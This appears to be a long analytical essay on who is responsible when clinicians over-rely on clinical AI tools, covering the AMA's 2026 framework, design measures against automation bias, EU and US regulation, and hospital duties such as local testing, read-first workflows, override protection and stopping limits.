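More than one party can be fully to blame for the same harm. If two people push a car over a cliff together, the guilt of one does not reduce the guilt of the other. Similarly, a clinician who ignores an obvious error is no less careless because the hospital was careless too. Compensation, however, must be divided among those who pay it, because the patient's loss has a definite size. Smith and colleagues write of a "proportion of responsibility" that varies with each incident, which describes compensation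 better than blame.

That answer does not solve the psychological problem, because people may feel less responsible even when they are not. The better remedy is to give each party a different duty. Nobody in Darley and Latané's experiment had the job of calling for help. In the sepsis case, the company could be required to report missing inputs, the head of informatics to compare alerts with confirmed cases each month, and the doctor to examine any patient whose condition worries her. None of them could then assume that another was doing the same work. An agreement that only declares all parties jointly responsible for safety encourages the neglect that the objection predicts.

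### The AMA framework of October 2026

The AMA adopted several of these grounds in a governance framework that it published on 13 October 2026. The framework covers agentic AI (systems that can carry out tasks with some independence) used for clinical functions such as monitoring, triage or diagnosis. In a summary for the *National Law Review*, Kallur lists its four questions: what clinical function the AI performs; what evidence shows it can do so and what happens if it fails; what it may do and under whose oversight; and who is accountable for its risks and outcomes.

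The AMA wants accountability to follow each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm. Authority is a useful addition to the earlier list because it can differ from control. For example, a doctor may have the authority to override a recommendation but no time to examine it. The AMA does not include benefit among its criteria, and professional role matters only to the extent that it gives someone authority.

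The AMA also recommends that providers regularly reassess the evidence and the AI's permitted scope. That scope matters because the argument for holding the clinician solely responsible relies heavily on her making the final decision. If a hospital allows a system to reorder the patient queue overnight without human approval, she no longer makes that decision, and the people who gave the system that authority bear more responsibility.

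The framework is not binding, and Kallur's summary gives no rule for cases where the criteria conflict, such as when a company understands a risk best but only the hospital can change the workflow. The AMA followed the framework on 29 October with a brief on liability. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes the brief as building on the AMA's earlier guidance. As an association of physicians, the AMA has an interest in where the burden falls, and so does any hospital that applies the framework, since it would be dividing responsibility among its supplier, its employees and itself.

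## What designers are expected to do

The designer of an AI system decides, before a clinician uses it, whether it recommends a treatment or only supplies information, what appears beside the output, when it gives no output, how it states its limits and what it records. These decisions affect how easily the clinician can notice the system's errors. Researchers have tested several of these design choices, and some popular remedies for automation bias reduced it much less than their supporters had hoped.

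### Recommending or informing

Decision support commonly recommends a course of action, which the clinician accepts or replaces. In Britain, the Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation) project compared this arrangement with several alternatives. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes six arrangements, one of them without AI.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the clinician does |
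|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Decides with the patient |
| Recommendation | Recommends a treatment from the patient's records | Accepts or replaces it after talking to the patient |
| Information only | Highlights relevant records and risk figures | Decides with the patient |
| Recommendation with information | Does both | Decides with the patient |
| AI conversation, for efficiency | Talks to the patient and agrees on a decision | Signs it off or arranges a consultation |
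| AI conversation, for quality | Talks to the patient, then passes on the conversation with a recommendation | Talks to the patient before deciding |

Twenty-one clinicians each held three mock consultations, most with actors as patients. Those in diabetes care had to decide whether to move a patient to insulin, and those in obstetrics had to decide whether to advise a caesarean section. The researchers scripted the AI's output so that, in each specialty, it matched clinical guidance for one patient, contradicted it for another, and offered a single option for a third patient for whom the right course was unclear.

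The clinicians generally preferred the version that only supplied information. They liked being given risk figures they couldn't recall themselves, but some objected that a recommendation alone gave a black-and-white answer to a question of judgement. Those who disagreed with a recommendation often began to doubt themselves. One diabetes doctor felt pressured to start insulin but would have been more comfortable continuing with lifestyle changes. When the AI had already agreed on a decision with the patient, every clinician still arranged a consultation, so the arrangement intended to be efficient probably saved little time.

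Lawton and colleagues call the pressure to follow a recommendation "algorithmic deference". It differs from automation bias in that the clinician has thought for herself and disagrees with the recommendation. She follows it because rejecting it would be harder to defend if the patient came to harm. A better explanation on the screen may not help her much, since she already suspects that the output is wrong.

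Lawton and colleagues want companies to concentrate on tools that inform, at least until Britain reforms its product liability law. There is little evidence that this would prevent automation bias. The project recorded clinicians' preferences and feelings but not how often wrong outputs misled them, and its 21 participants, spread over six arrangements, were almost certainly too few to settle that question. The foundation of the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, paid for the research and has an interest in the answer.

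Information can also bias clinicians when it comes without advice. The pathologists whom Rosbach and colleagues studied anchored on a percentage alone. But a clinician who sees a wrong risk figure still has to decide what to do, whereas a wrong recommendation gives her a decision she can simply accept. According to *SimClinician* (2025), which describes a simulator for studying how psychologists work with AI, how often clinicians override advice depends on whether it is categorical or probabilistic and on how assertive it sounds. A company that decides to recommend treatments can still word its recommendations cautiously.

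### Confidence, explanations and missing inputs

Gitau argues that a system should display how confident its prediction is, and that this figure should be calibrated. Calibration means that among all the predictions with a stated confidence of c, a share c are correct:

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c

About 70% of the predictions with a stated confidence of 70% should be right. Suppose a model gives a bone marrow cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell, the type that doctors count to diagnose the cancer multiple myeloma. If the screen displays only "plasma cell", doctors can't see how uncertain the prediction is, and it could contribute to a decision to start chemotherapy. Gitau adds that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so a company can't just display the model's raw score.

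Calibration helps a clinician decide how carefully to check a prediction, but it does not show which of the predictions made with 70% confidence are wrong. Designers have often hoped that explanations would help clinicians identify those errors.

An important 2023 study did not bear out this hope. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which a patient suddenly cannot breathe properly. For each patient, the clinicians judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease). They saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three of which came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts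 of the chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a news article from the researchers' university, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so an attentive clinician had a chance to see that something was wrong.

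| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from a baseline of 73.0% without AI. Heatmaps recovered about 2 points of the loss from the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a modest benefit is possible. But clinicians who saw the heatmaps still did far worse with the biased model than without AI. The result was awkward for regulators, who had recently called for explanations to limit the harm from model errors.

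Later research has also found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with an explanation added, but the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from faces, clinicians found the AI's support useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on how well they diagnosed. Designers should therefore be wary of customer surveys in which users praise an explanation. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in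 the joint performance of people and AI with and without explanations.

The effort of checking may explain much of this. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A heatmap often saves little effort, because the doctor must still read the X-ray to know whether the coloured area matters. A drug alert could save more by showing the patient's kidney result next to the guideline sentence that sets the limit. Some clinicians in the Shared CAIRE project similarly asked for references beside the statistics so that they could verify them.

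A notice that an input is missing is even easier to use. In the hypothetical sepsis case, one line stating when the last blood test result arrived would have given the night doctor a reason not to be reassured by the lack of an alert, and she could have understood it in seconds. The case for such notices rests more on how little effort they require than on experimental evidence.

### Prompts that force deliberation

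Designers can also add a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgement. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before AI, including checklists and pauses to consider an alternative diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, describes earlier research in which people relied less on wrong suggestions if they first had to consider why the AI might be mistaken. People often found the most effective prompts frustrating or cumbersome.

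Forcing prompts have had mixed results in medicine. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three different forcing prompts failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The prompts were particularly ineffective for participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking, so the people who most need a prompt may benefit least from it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports that forcing physicians to make their own assessment did not help them oversee a malfunctioning system. The physicians also took longer, though the researchers suggest that the extra work might preserve diagnostic skill. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models, cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

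A company could reasonably reserve these prompts for a few dangerous decisions, such as withholding treatment from a patient whose results are getting worse. If every patient triggers one, staff will probably learn to click through it. Having clinicians commit to a judgement before seeing any output is a larger change to the working day, and the hospital has to organise it.

### When the system gives no answer

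A designer could instead withhold the predictions most likely to be wrong, an approach computer scientists call selective prediction. Gitau favours it for bone marrow analysis, where a system could leave unusual cells unclassified and pass them to an expert. Researchers have mostly evaluated the idea in simulations, which assume that a clinician who learns that the AI has withheld a prediction will decide exactly as she would have without AI.

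*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states. The study used 45 real cases of respiratory failure and the same three possible causes as the 2023 experiment. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A patient may need any combination of the three or none, so the AI could withhold one prediction and still display the others.

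Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, at least one of the AI's predictions was likely to mislead. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and the other 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of those likely to mislead. Before continuing, the second group had to confirm that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the condition.

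| Treatment decisions where the prediction was likely to mislead | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the extra overtreatment, but clinicians missed about as many needed treatments when the AI abstained as when it displayed a wrong prediction. These omission errors occurred even though the system announced each abstention and the clinicians had confirmed that they knew what it meant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may still have read an abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the predictions still on the screen came to mind more easily. They add that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment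 in these patients.

Despite these figures, withholding a prediction is still a reasonable choice when a company knows it is probably wrong. Hiding such predictions led to far less overtreatment than showing them, with about the same number of missed treatments. But the experiment shows that withholding a prediction has an influence of its own. A designer could ask the clinician to record her own assessment of each withheld condition, which would at least prompt her to consider it, though this remedy also needs testing.

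The result has several limits. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and deliberately withheld a few correct ones as well. A real system wouldn't know the true diagnoses, so it would let some wrong predictions through. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. The main analysis compares each AI condition with the baseline rather than with the other AI condition, so the apparent recovery from 50% to 55% is less certain than the rise in missed treatments.

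Experience with decision support may help clinicians handle abstention. Abstention raised the rate of missed treatments by 13 percentage points over the baseline among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice, and by 2 points among those who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was not designed to compare such subgroups.

Many systems do not show why no alert has fired. The software may have assessed the patient and found a low risk, it may have lacked the data to assess him, or it may not cover patients like him. The clinician needs to know which of these applies, and a designer can give each its own display with little effort.

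### Stating limits and keeping records

Companies often state a system's accuracy in a manual that few clinicians open. Vicente and Matute tested the effect of reading about errors just before starting work. In their first experiment, 175 university students classified tissue samples for an invented disease according to whether dark or light cells predominated. They classified 60 samples with advice from a systematically biased AI, then 25 alone. Beforehand, one group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another read that it was correct 80% of the time, and a third received no figure.

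The two figures mean the same thing, but students who read about the 20% followed fewer wrong suggestions. They also picked up less of the AI's bias, which otherwise carried over into the samples they judged without it. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and biases had a similar effect. A third experiment added a group that worked without AI. This group made fewer errors than people who had AI advice, even those who had been warned.

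An on-screen warning is therefore useful but not enough. A warning did not protect the medical students in the prescribing experiment from faulty alerts either, though nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it. The tissue task was unusually easy to check, since anyone could see which colour predominated. A warning probably helps most when the user can act on it at a glance.

General warnings also don't tell a clinician whether the system suits her patient, which is what she most needs to know. An instruction to check everything mainly helps the company defend itself. Lawton and colleagues want companies to explain what a system is for, where they validated it, what its training data left out and at what threshold it classifies a patient as high-risk. A short notice that the validation included no one under 18 would be more useful to a doctor treating a 15-year-old than an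 overall accuracy figure, because she could act on it.

Designers also decide what the software saves, which limits what a hospital can learn afterwards, because it cannot reconstruct a screen that was not saved. *SimClinician* records whether the clinician accepts, overrides or defers each piece of advice, which is a sensible minimum. Gitau adds that disagreeing should be easy and that companies should use the patterns of error to improve the model. If an override requires a written reason and an acceptance takes one click, the records will overstate clinicians' satisfaction with the advice.

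### Testing the clinician and the system together

Companies usually advertise the accuracy of the model alone. This figure can mislead even as a measure of the model. Gitau notes that plasma cells may make up as little as 1% of the cells in a bone marrow sample. If they make up 5%, a model that never identifies one is still 95% accurate.

A better measure would still leave out the clinician. Let a be the share of outputs that are right, r the share of cases that clinicians get right when the output is right, and w the share they get right when it is wrong. Then

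joint accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

Clinicians can make more accurate decisions with a less accurate system if its errors are easier to spot. Suppose one system is right in 95% of cases but shows only its conclusion, and clinicians using it get 85% of cases right when it is right and only 20% when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 82%. A second system is right in only 92% of cases, but its errors are easier to spot, so clinicians get 60% right when it is wrong. If they still get 85% right when it is right, their overall accuracy is 83%. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating decision support, similarly holds that two systems with identical technical performance may produce entirely different clinical outcomes.

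Only a test that includes wrong outputs can measure w. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that its participants saw only correct advice. The experiment could therefore show whether explanations help people accept correct advice, but not whether they also make people more likely to accept wrong advice.

The test also needs a comparison without AI, which the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues lacked. The 2023 experiment on respiratory failure had one. The standard model without heatmaps raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. By a rough calculation, the overall benefit would disappear if about one patient in five received predictions as bad as the biased model's. A hospital with many patients over 80 would want to know this before buying such a system.

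The wrong outputs should include missed findings as well as false alarms, and they should resemble the errors the real model makes. Sánchez points out that experiments with simulated advice, such as the mammography experiment, measure how people respond to what they believe is an AI, not how they use an actual product.

When designers test for automation bias, the hardest problem is deciding how often the system should be wrong. Frequent errors make participants more alert than they would be in practice, so the product looks safer than it is. But if the system errs once in 200 cases, the company needs 20,000 readings to observe 100 responses to a wrong output. A practical compromise is to plant errors more often in a first study, treat its results as provisional, and then track overrides and outcomes in the hospitals that buy the system.

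### What the law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires designers to make high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic AI, transparent enough for a hospital to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health. Article 14 requires designers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias, and to interpret the output correctly and disregard or override it.

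Making clinicians aware of automation bias is a modest goal, because a company could meet it with a warning that changes few decisions. Vicente and Matute observe that current legislation does not define adequate human supervision. A company that wants to go beyond formal compliance would have to measure how many wrong outputs clinicians catch.

Neither article applies to these systems yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need independent safety certification, including many medical devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use as far as possible, taking into account users' training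 and surroundings.

In the United States, designers' duties depend first on whether the software is legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software for professionals, but not software that analyses medical images. To be exempt, the software must also let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on them.

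The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets this exemption in guidance that is not legally binding. In the 2022 version, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives one specific answer instead of a list of options. Under the more lenient January 2026 revision, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

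Both versions rely on the clinician's ability to review the basis for a recommendation. That ability is worth protecting, but the heatmap experiment is a reason not to expect too much from it. Clinicians in that experiment could see that a prediction was based on irrelevant parts of an X-ray, but this did not prevent most of the harm.

### The reply that designers cannot control the bedside

A company can object that it does not control how many patients a doctor sees or how tired she is. It also cannot stop a hospital from using its product for the wrong patients. Lawton and colleagues describe how a hospital can turn a diagnostic tool meant to inform into one that recommends, by linking it to a protocol that prescribes the next step. If a hospital does this against the company's instructions, the hospital bears most of the blame for the resulting errors.

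Designers don't control clinicians' working conditions, but neither did the researchers in the experiments on heatmaps and withheld predictions. They changed only what appeared on the screen, and the clinicians' decisions changed with it. The company has full control of the screen. If its contracts give it access to the records, it can also see patterns that no single clinician can. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that developers and hospitals may be better placed than physicians under time pressure to detect malfunctions at scale. If the records show that doctors accept nearly every output within two seconds, the company should warn its customers or change the design.

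No design reliably removes automation bias, so a company is not at fault for failing to remove it, provided that it used the measures that do some good. But for the same reason, the company cannot cite the clinician as the safeguard that makes an error-prone product acceptable. If clinicians catch four in ten wrong outputs in its own tests, it should tell hospitals that the other six will probably influence a patient's care, and decide on that basis whether the product is safe enough to sell.

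## What hospitals and their administrators are expected to do

Once a company has delivered its software, most of the decisions belong to the hospital. A hospital can install even a carefully designed sepsis alert on a ward where nobody has time to question it. Administrators choose the tool, have it tested on local patients, name someone responsible for it, and decide whether clinicians see its output before or after forming their own view. They also fund the time for checking, train staff, protect clinicians who override the tool, monitor results, and stop using it when it passes a limit they set in advance. Few hospitals refuse any of these tasks outright, but they are more likely to leave some half done, usually with signs that an outsider can look for.

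### Choosing a tool and testing it on local patients

A hospital should start with a decision it wants to improve. If patients with sepsis get antibiotics late because the laboratory is slow, alerting doctors sooner will achieve little. The hospital should also ask whether the vendor has shown that the tool improves patients' health or only clinicians' decisions, because better decisions don't guarantee better health. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes a large trial in which a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

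How much evidence a hospital should demand depends on how much harm an error could do. Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, sort uses into three tiers by how much harm a wrong output could cause and whether anyone could reverse it. Drafting a discharge summary is in the lowest tier and interpreting a guideline is in the middle one. Drug doses and ventilator settings are in the highest, which they would restrict to supervised research and pilots. The six authors agreed on these tiers by discussion and have not tested them, but the principle is sensible. If nobody can name the decision the tool was meant to improve a year after the purchase, the hospital has probably neglected this first task.

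The best-known argument for local testing is the independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model that Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in 2021. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, but it was 0.63 in Michigan. The area under the curve is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The alert would have fired in 18% of all hospital stays, but only 7% of the sepsis patients were people whom it flagged and doctors had failed to treat promptly.

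In 2022 Epic released a revised model with a different definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Two years later, another Michigan team showed that a poor test can easily make a model look more accurate than it is. The original model's area under the curve was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from a patient's whole stay, but only 0.53 when they counted just those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, which is a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection. A hospital's local test should therefore count only predictions made early enough to be useful.

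A weak model can still help if the hospital organises a good response to its output. In a randomised project at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, emergency patients received antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists could see Epic's alert. A hospital's local testing therefore has to cover both the model's accuracy and what staff do with its output.

The simplest method is to run the system silently for some weeks, hiding its output from clinicians, and compare the output with what happened to the patients. This need not take long. Suppose that 7% of patients develop sepsis and the vendor claims that the alert catches 80% of them. About 700 stays would yield 50 cases, of which the alert should catch about 40, give or take 5 or 6. If it catches only 17, as a model with Epic's 33% sensitivity would on average, the shortfall is obvious without statistical analysis. A clinician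 does need to review the records and decide which patients had sepsis, and hospitals are tempted to skip this step. If an administrator knows the vendor's accuracy figure but not the hospital's own, the hospital has probably skipped it.

### Naming someone who answers for the tool

A committee can approve a system, but one person should be responsible for it afterwards. That person needs protected hours, a deputy, and the authority to switch the system off without waiting for the next meeting. Someone more senior should expect a regular report and ask for it if it doesn't arrive. In the sepsis case, the monthly comparison could lapse because nobody above the head of informatics was expecting the result. A good check is to ask the night staff whom they would call if the alerts looked wrong, because naming someone in the policy is of little use if the staff don't know who it is.

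The wording of the policy may matter too. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), randomly divided 96 Chinese physicians into four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from ChatGPT and could then revise the diagnosis. Three of the groups each read a different statement about how responsibility was divided between the physician and the AI's developers, and saw a matching prompt before submitting their final answers.

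| What the physicians were told | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59% | 0.15 |
| The physician is fully responsible | 60% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility is equal | 50% | 0.38 |
| Responsibility is dynamic, with reminders when physician and AI disagree | 72% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible did not measurably help. Equal responsibility may have made them less accurate, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.07). It clearly made their confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. This fits the worry that people relax when they share a duty. The "dynamic" version did best, but it is unclear how much of this came from the division of responsibility and how much from a well-timed prompt to think again. The groups were small, and nobody faced real consequences. Still, a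 hospital has some reason to avoid a policy that makes everyone equally responsible for safe use.

### Who reads first

The hospital can arrange AI-assisted reading in three main ways. In a read-first workflow, the clinician commits to a judgement, then sees the AI output and may revise that judgement. In an AI-first workflow, the output is on the screen from the start. In a second-reader workflow, the AI replaces one of two human readers and reads the case separately, and another clinician settles any disagreement.

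In theory, reading first is better, because clinicians can't anchor on a number they haven't seen. The trial evidence is less clear. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the first two arrangements among 70 American physicians, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. In both, the system eventually summarised where it agreed and disagreed with the physician. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first averaged 75% with ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, and 82% after seeing the AI's response.

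The three-point difference between the workflows could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Reading first also took 57 seconds longer per case, which was not statistically significant. When six participants who didn't follow the instructions were excluded, the difference rose to 92 seconds and was significant.

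These results don't show that AI-first protects patients from automation bias. The AI working alone scored 87%, and the researchers planted no errors, so following it more closely would tend to raise physicians' scores. The trial provides only limited evidence about the harm. Among the physicians who read first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's response and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory and want its findings tested in real clinical settings.

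In an earlier experiment, *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Radiologists who read the X-rays before seeing the AI's output were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds afterward. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its output first gained only marginally from following it more often, because they also followed its mistakes. The order made minimal difference for findings that threatened the animal's life. To the researchers' surprise, reading the X-rays first took no longer.

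Other research is mixed on whether reading first helps. According to Fogliato and colleagues, one experiment with lay people found that it reduced reliance on wrong advice, another found a marginal gain in accuracy, and a third found no difference. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed the case to the other. This counts against making read-first a universal rule. But agreeing with a good system raises average accuracy, so a hospital that cares most about rare, serious errors can reasonably give such averages less weight.

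AI-first reading is particularly weak when the system misses something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports eye-tracking results from the British breast-screening experiment. When readers had the AI, they fixed their gaze slightly less often and for less time on the cancers it had missed. They spent a median of 25 seconds on examinations without prompts and 34 seconds on those with four or more. The differences in gaze are too small to explain the whole fall in sensitivity. The test was also unusually hard, because its 60 cases included 14 false negatives and 14 with false positives, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

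Using AI as a second reader suits screening services that already use two readers. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) used past records from 50,000 women at two NHS centres, and 22 readers settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. The share of cancers found and the share of healthy women correctly cleared were each no more than five percentage points lower than with two human readers, which was the margin the researchers had set. The first reader still judges independently, but the arbitrator may defer to the AI, and there is no second human reader who might catch what the first one missed.

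Having clinicians assess a case before they see the AI's output is more complicated with language models, because the clinician's assessment can influence that output. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, but in only 3% when the AI did, even though the researchers had told the model to ignore the physician's view. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which examined eight models, similarly reports that a clinician's stated reasoning can change the AI's later advice for better or worse. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should have clinicians record theirs first, somewhere the model can't read it.

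The right workflow depends on the tool. Showing clinicians the AI's output first is reasonable where trials show that the system is much better than unaided staff and its errors are easy to spot. Having clinicians read the case themselves first makes more sense where a missed finding would be serious and a wrong output looks plausible. It may also help the clinician if a patient sues. AJMC (2026) reports that mock jurors sided with the patient more often when a radiologist had read a scan only once, with the AI's output in view.

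Many hospitals probably accept the software's default settings without deciding whether clinicians should read a case before seeing its output. Where a hospital does require clinicians to read first, the timestamps will show whether they do. If most first opinions take two seconds, or clinicians enter "normal" for everyone and correct it afterwards, they are not actually reading first.

### What an extra minute buys

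Reading first usually costs time, and an invented example shows what a hospital might get for it. A radiology department reads 5,000 scans a year with an AI-first workflow. The AI is wrong on 300 of them, and radiologists follow it in 30% of those, which makes 90 errors. Suppose that reading first would halve that rate and take one extra minute per scan:

errors averted = 300 × (0.30 − 0.15) = 45

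cost of each = 5,000 minutes / 45 ≈ 111 minutes

The department would need about 83 more hours of radiologists' time a year. At a hypothetical £120 an hour, this would cost about £10,000, or £222 for each error prevented.

That estimate is probably too favourable, because people who read first also reject more correct advice. Suppose the AI is right on 200 scans a year that the radiologist alone would get wrong. If she accepts 60% of these corrections when she sees the AI's answer first, and 50% when she reads the scan first, reading first loses 20 corrections. The net gain is then 25 errors averted, at 200 minutes or £400 each. Losing 45 corrections would cancel the gain entirely. The halving is also an assumption, so a hospital should measure both effects in a pilot before it commits the money.

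Local testing can help a hospital avert more errors with the same amount of extra reading time. Suppose it shows that 200 of the 300 wrong outputs come from 1,000 scans, all of patients with earlier surgery. Requiring radiologists to read only these 1,000 scans before seeing the output would avert 30 errors and take 1,000 extra minutes, or about 33 minutes per error averted (before subtracting any lost corrections).

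A radiologist can't give herself more time to read scans before seeing the AI's output. The head of department sets how many scans she must read in a session, and the hospital's executives and board decide whether to pay for more sessions. If they order her to read each scan before seeing the output but keep the same target, she must take the time from another patient or rush one of the two readings. She will probably rush, and the number of errors will stay about the same even though the hospital has a policy to show inspectors.

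Administrators are therefore responsible for much of what results, because they control the time available for checking and can see how many errors are likely over a year, even though nobody can say which scans will be affected. Refusing to fund the minute isn't automatically wrong, because the same 83 hours might prevent more harm in an emergency department with no doctor on Sunday nights. But administrators should make that comparison and record their reasons. If they never ask what checking would cost, they have still chosen not to fund it, and they can't fairly blame the resulting errors on individual inattention.

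Clinicians also need time after the first reading to check the sources behind a model's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. When the model's advice carried a supporting citation, they were more likely to adopt correct advice that contradicted their own wrong answer (77%, compared with 34%), but also much less likely to resist wrong advice (35%, compared with 92%). A citation protects a patient only if somebody has time to open it and judge whether it supports the claim. If hospitals don't fund this time, staff will check citations after hours, or the acceptance times in the records will be too short for anyone to have read the source.

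### Training staff and protecting overrides

Hospitals often buy a general course on AI, which is the easiest training to arrange but probably the least useful. Staff need to know how the specific tool performs on their own patients, including which groups it performed poorly for in the local test, and what a blank screen means. They should also practise on cases where the output is wrong. Even after good training, physicians who have studied AI still follow wrong advice, and training can't replace enough time or a sensible workflow. A hospital may also report that everyone completed the course when temporary night staff who joined last week haven't been told about the tool's known faults.

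Clinicians also need to be able to disagree with the system without being penalized. The hospital should promise not to discipline anyone for a reasoned override that turns out badly, and it should review cases where following the AI caused harm as closely as cases where overriding it did. If managers ask for a written explanation only when doctors depart from the AI, or treat low agreement with it as a performance problem, they teach doctors to agree. This pressure also affects who is legally exposed when a hospital requires clinicians to use the system.

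Hospitals can identify a department where overriding has become too difficult by comparing its recorded overrides with the AI's known errors. In the example, the AI is wrong on 300 scans a year. If the department records only 60 overrides, radiologists must have accepted at least 240 wrong outputs, even if every override was correct. That is at least 80% of the wrong outputs, far above the 30% that the hospital had assumed. A low override rate can't be a sign of a good product if the known error rate is several times higher.

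### Monitoring, and the limit at which use stops

A system that passed its local test can deteriorate when patients, equipment or record-keeping change. Some monitoring can run automatically. In the sepsis case, for example, a daily count of incoming results would have exposed the renamed blood test within a day or two. Measuring accuracy requires people to establish the right answer without relying on the AI. The hospital should also use its records to measure how often the AI's output leads a clinician to change a correct judgement to a wrong one.

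The hospital should set a numerical stopping limit before the tool goes live. Suppose the radiology department has 100 randomly chosen scans read again each month by someone who can't see the AI's output. At the expected error rate of 6%, about six of the AI's outputs will be wrong. The hospital decides to suspend the tool and investigate if the number reaches 12. Chance alone would trigger this limit in fewer than 2% of months, or about once in five years. If the true error rate doubled to 12%, the number of errors would reach the limit in a little over half of months, and at least once in three months about nine times in ten. A lower limit would detect the problem sooner but cause more false alarms. Administrators should weigh that tradeoff in advance, before anyone has an interest in explaining away a bad month.

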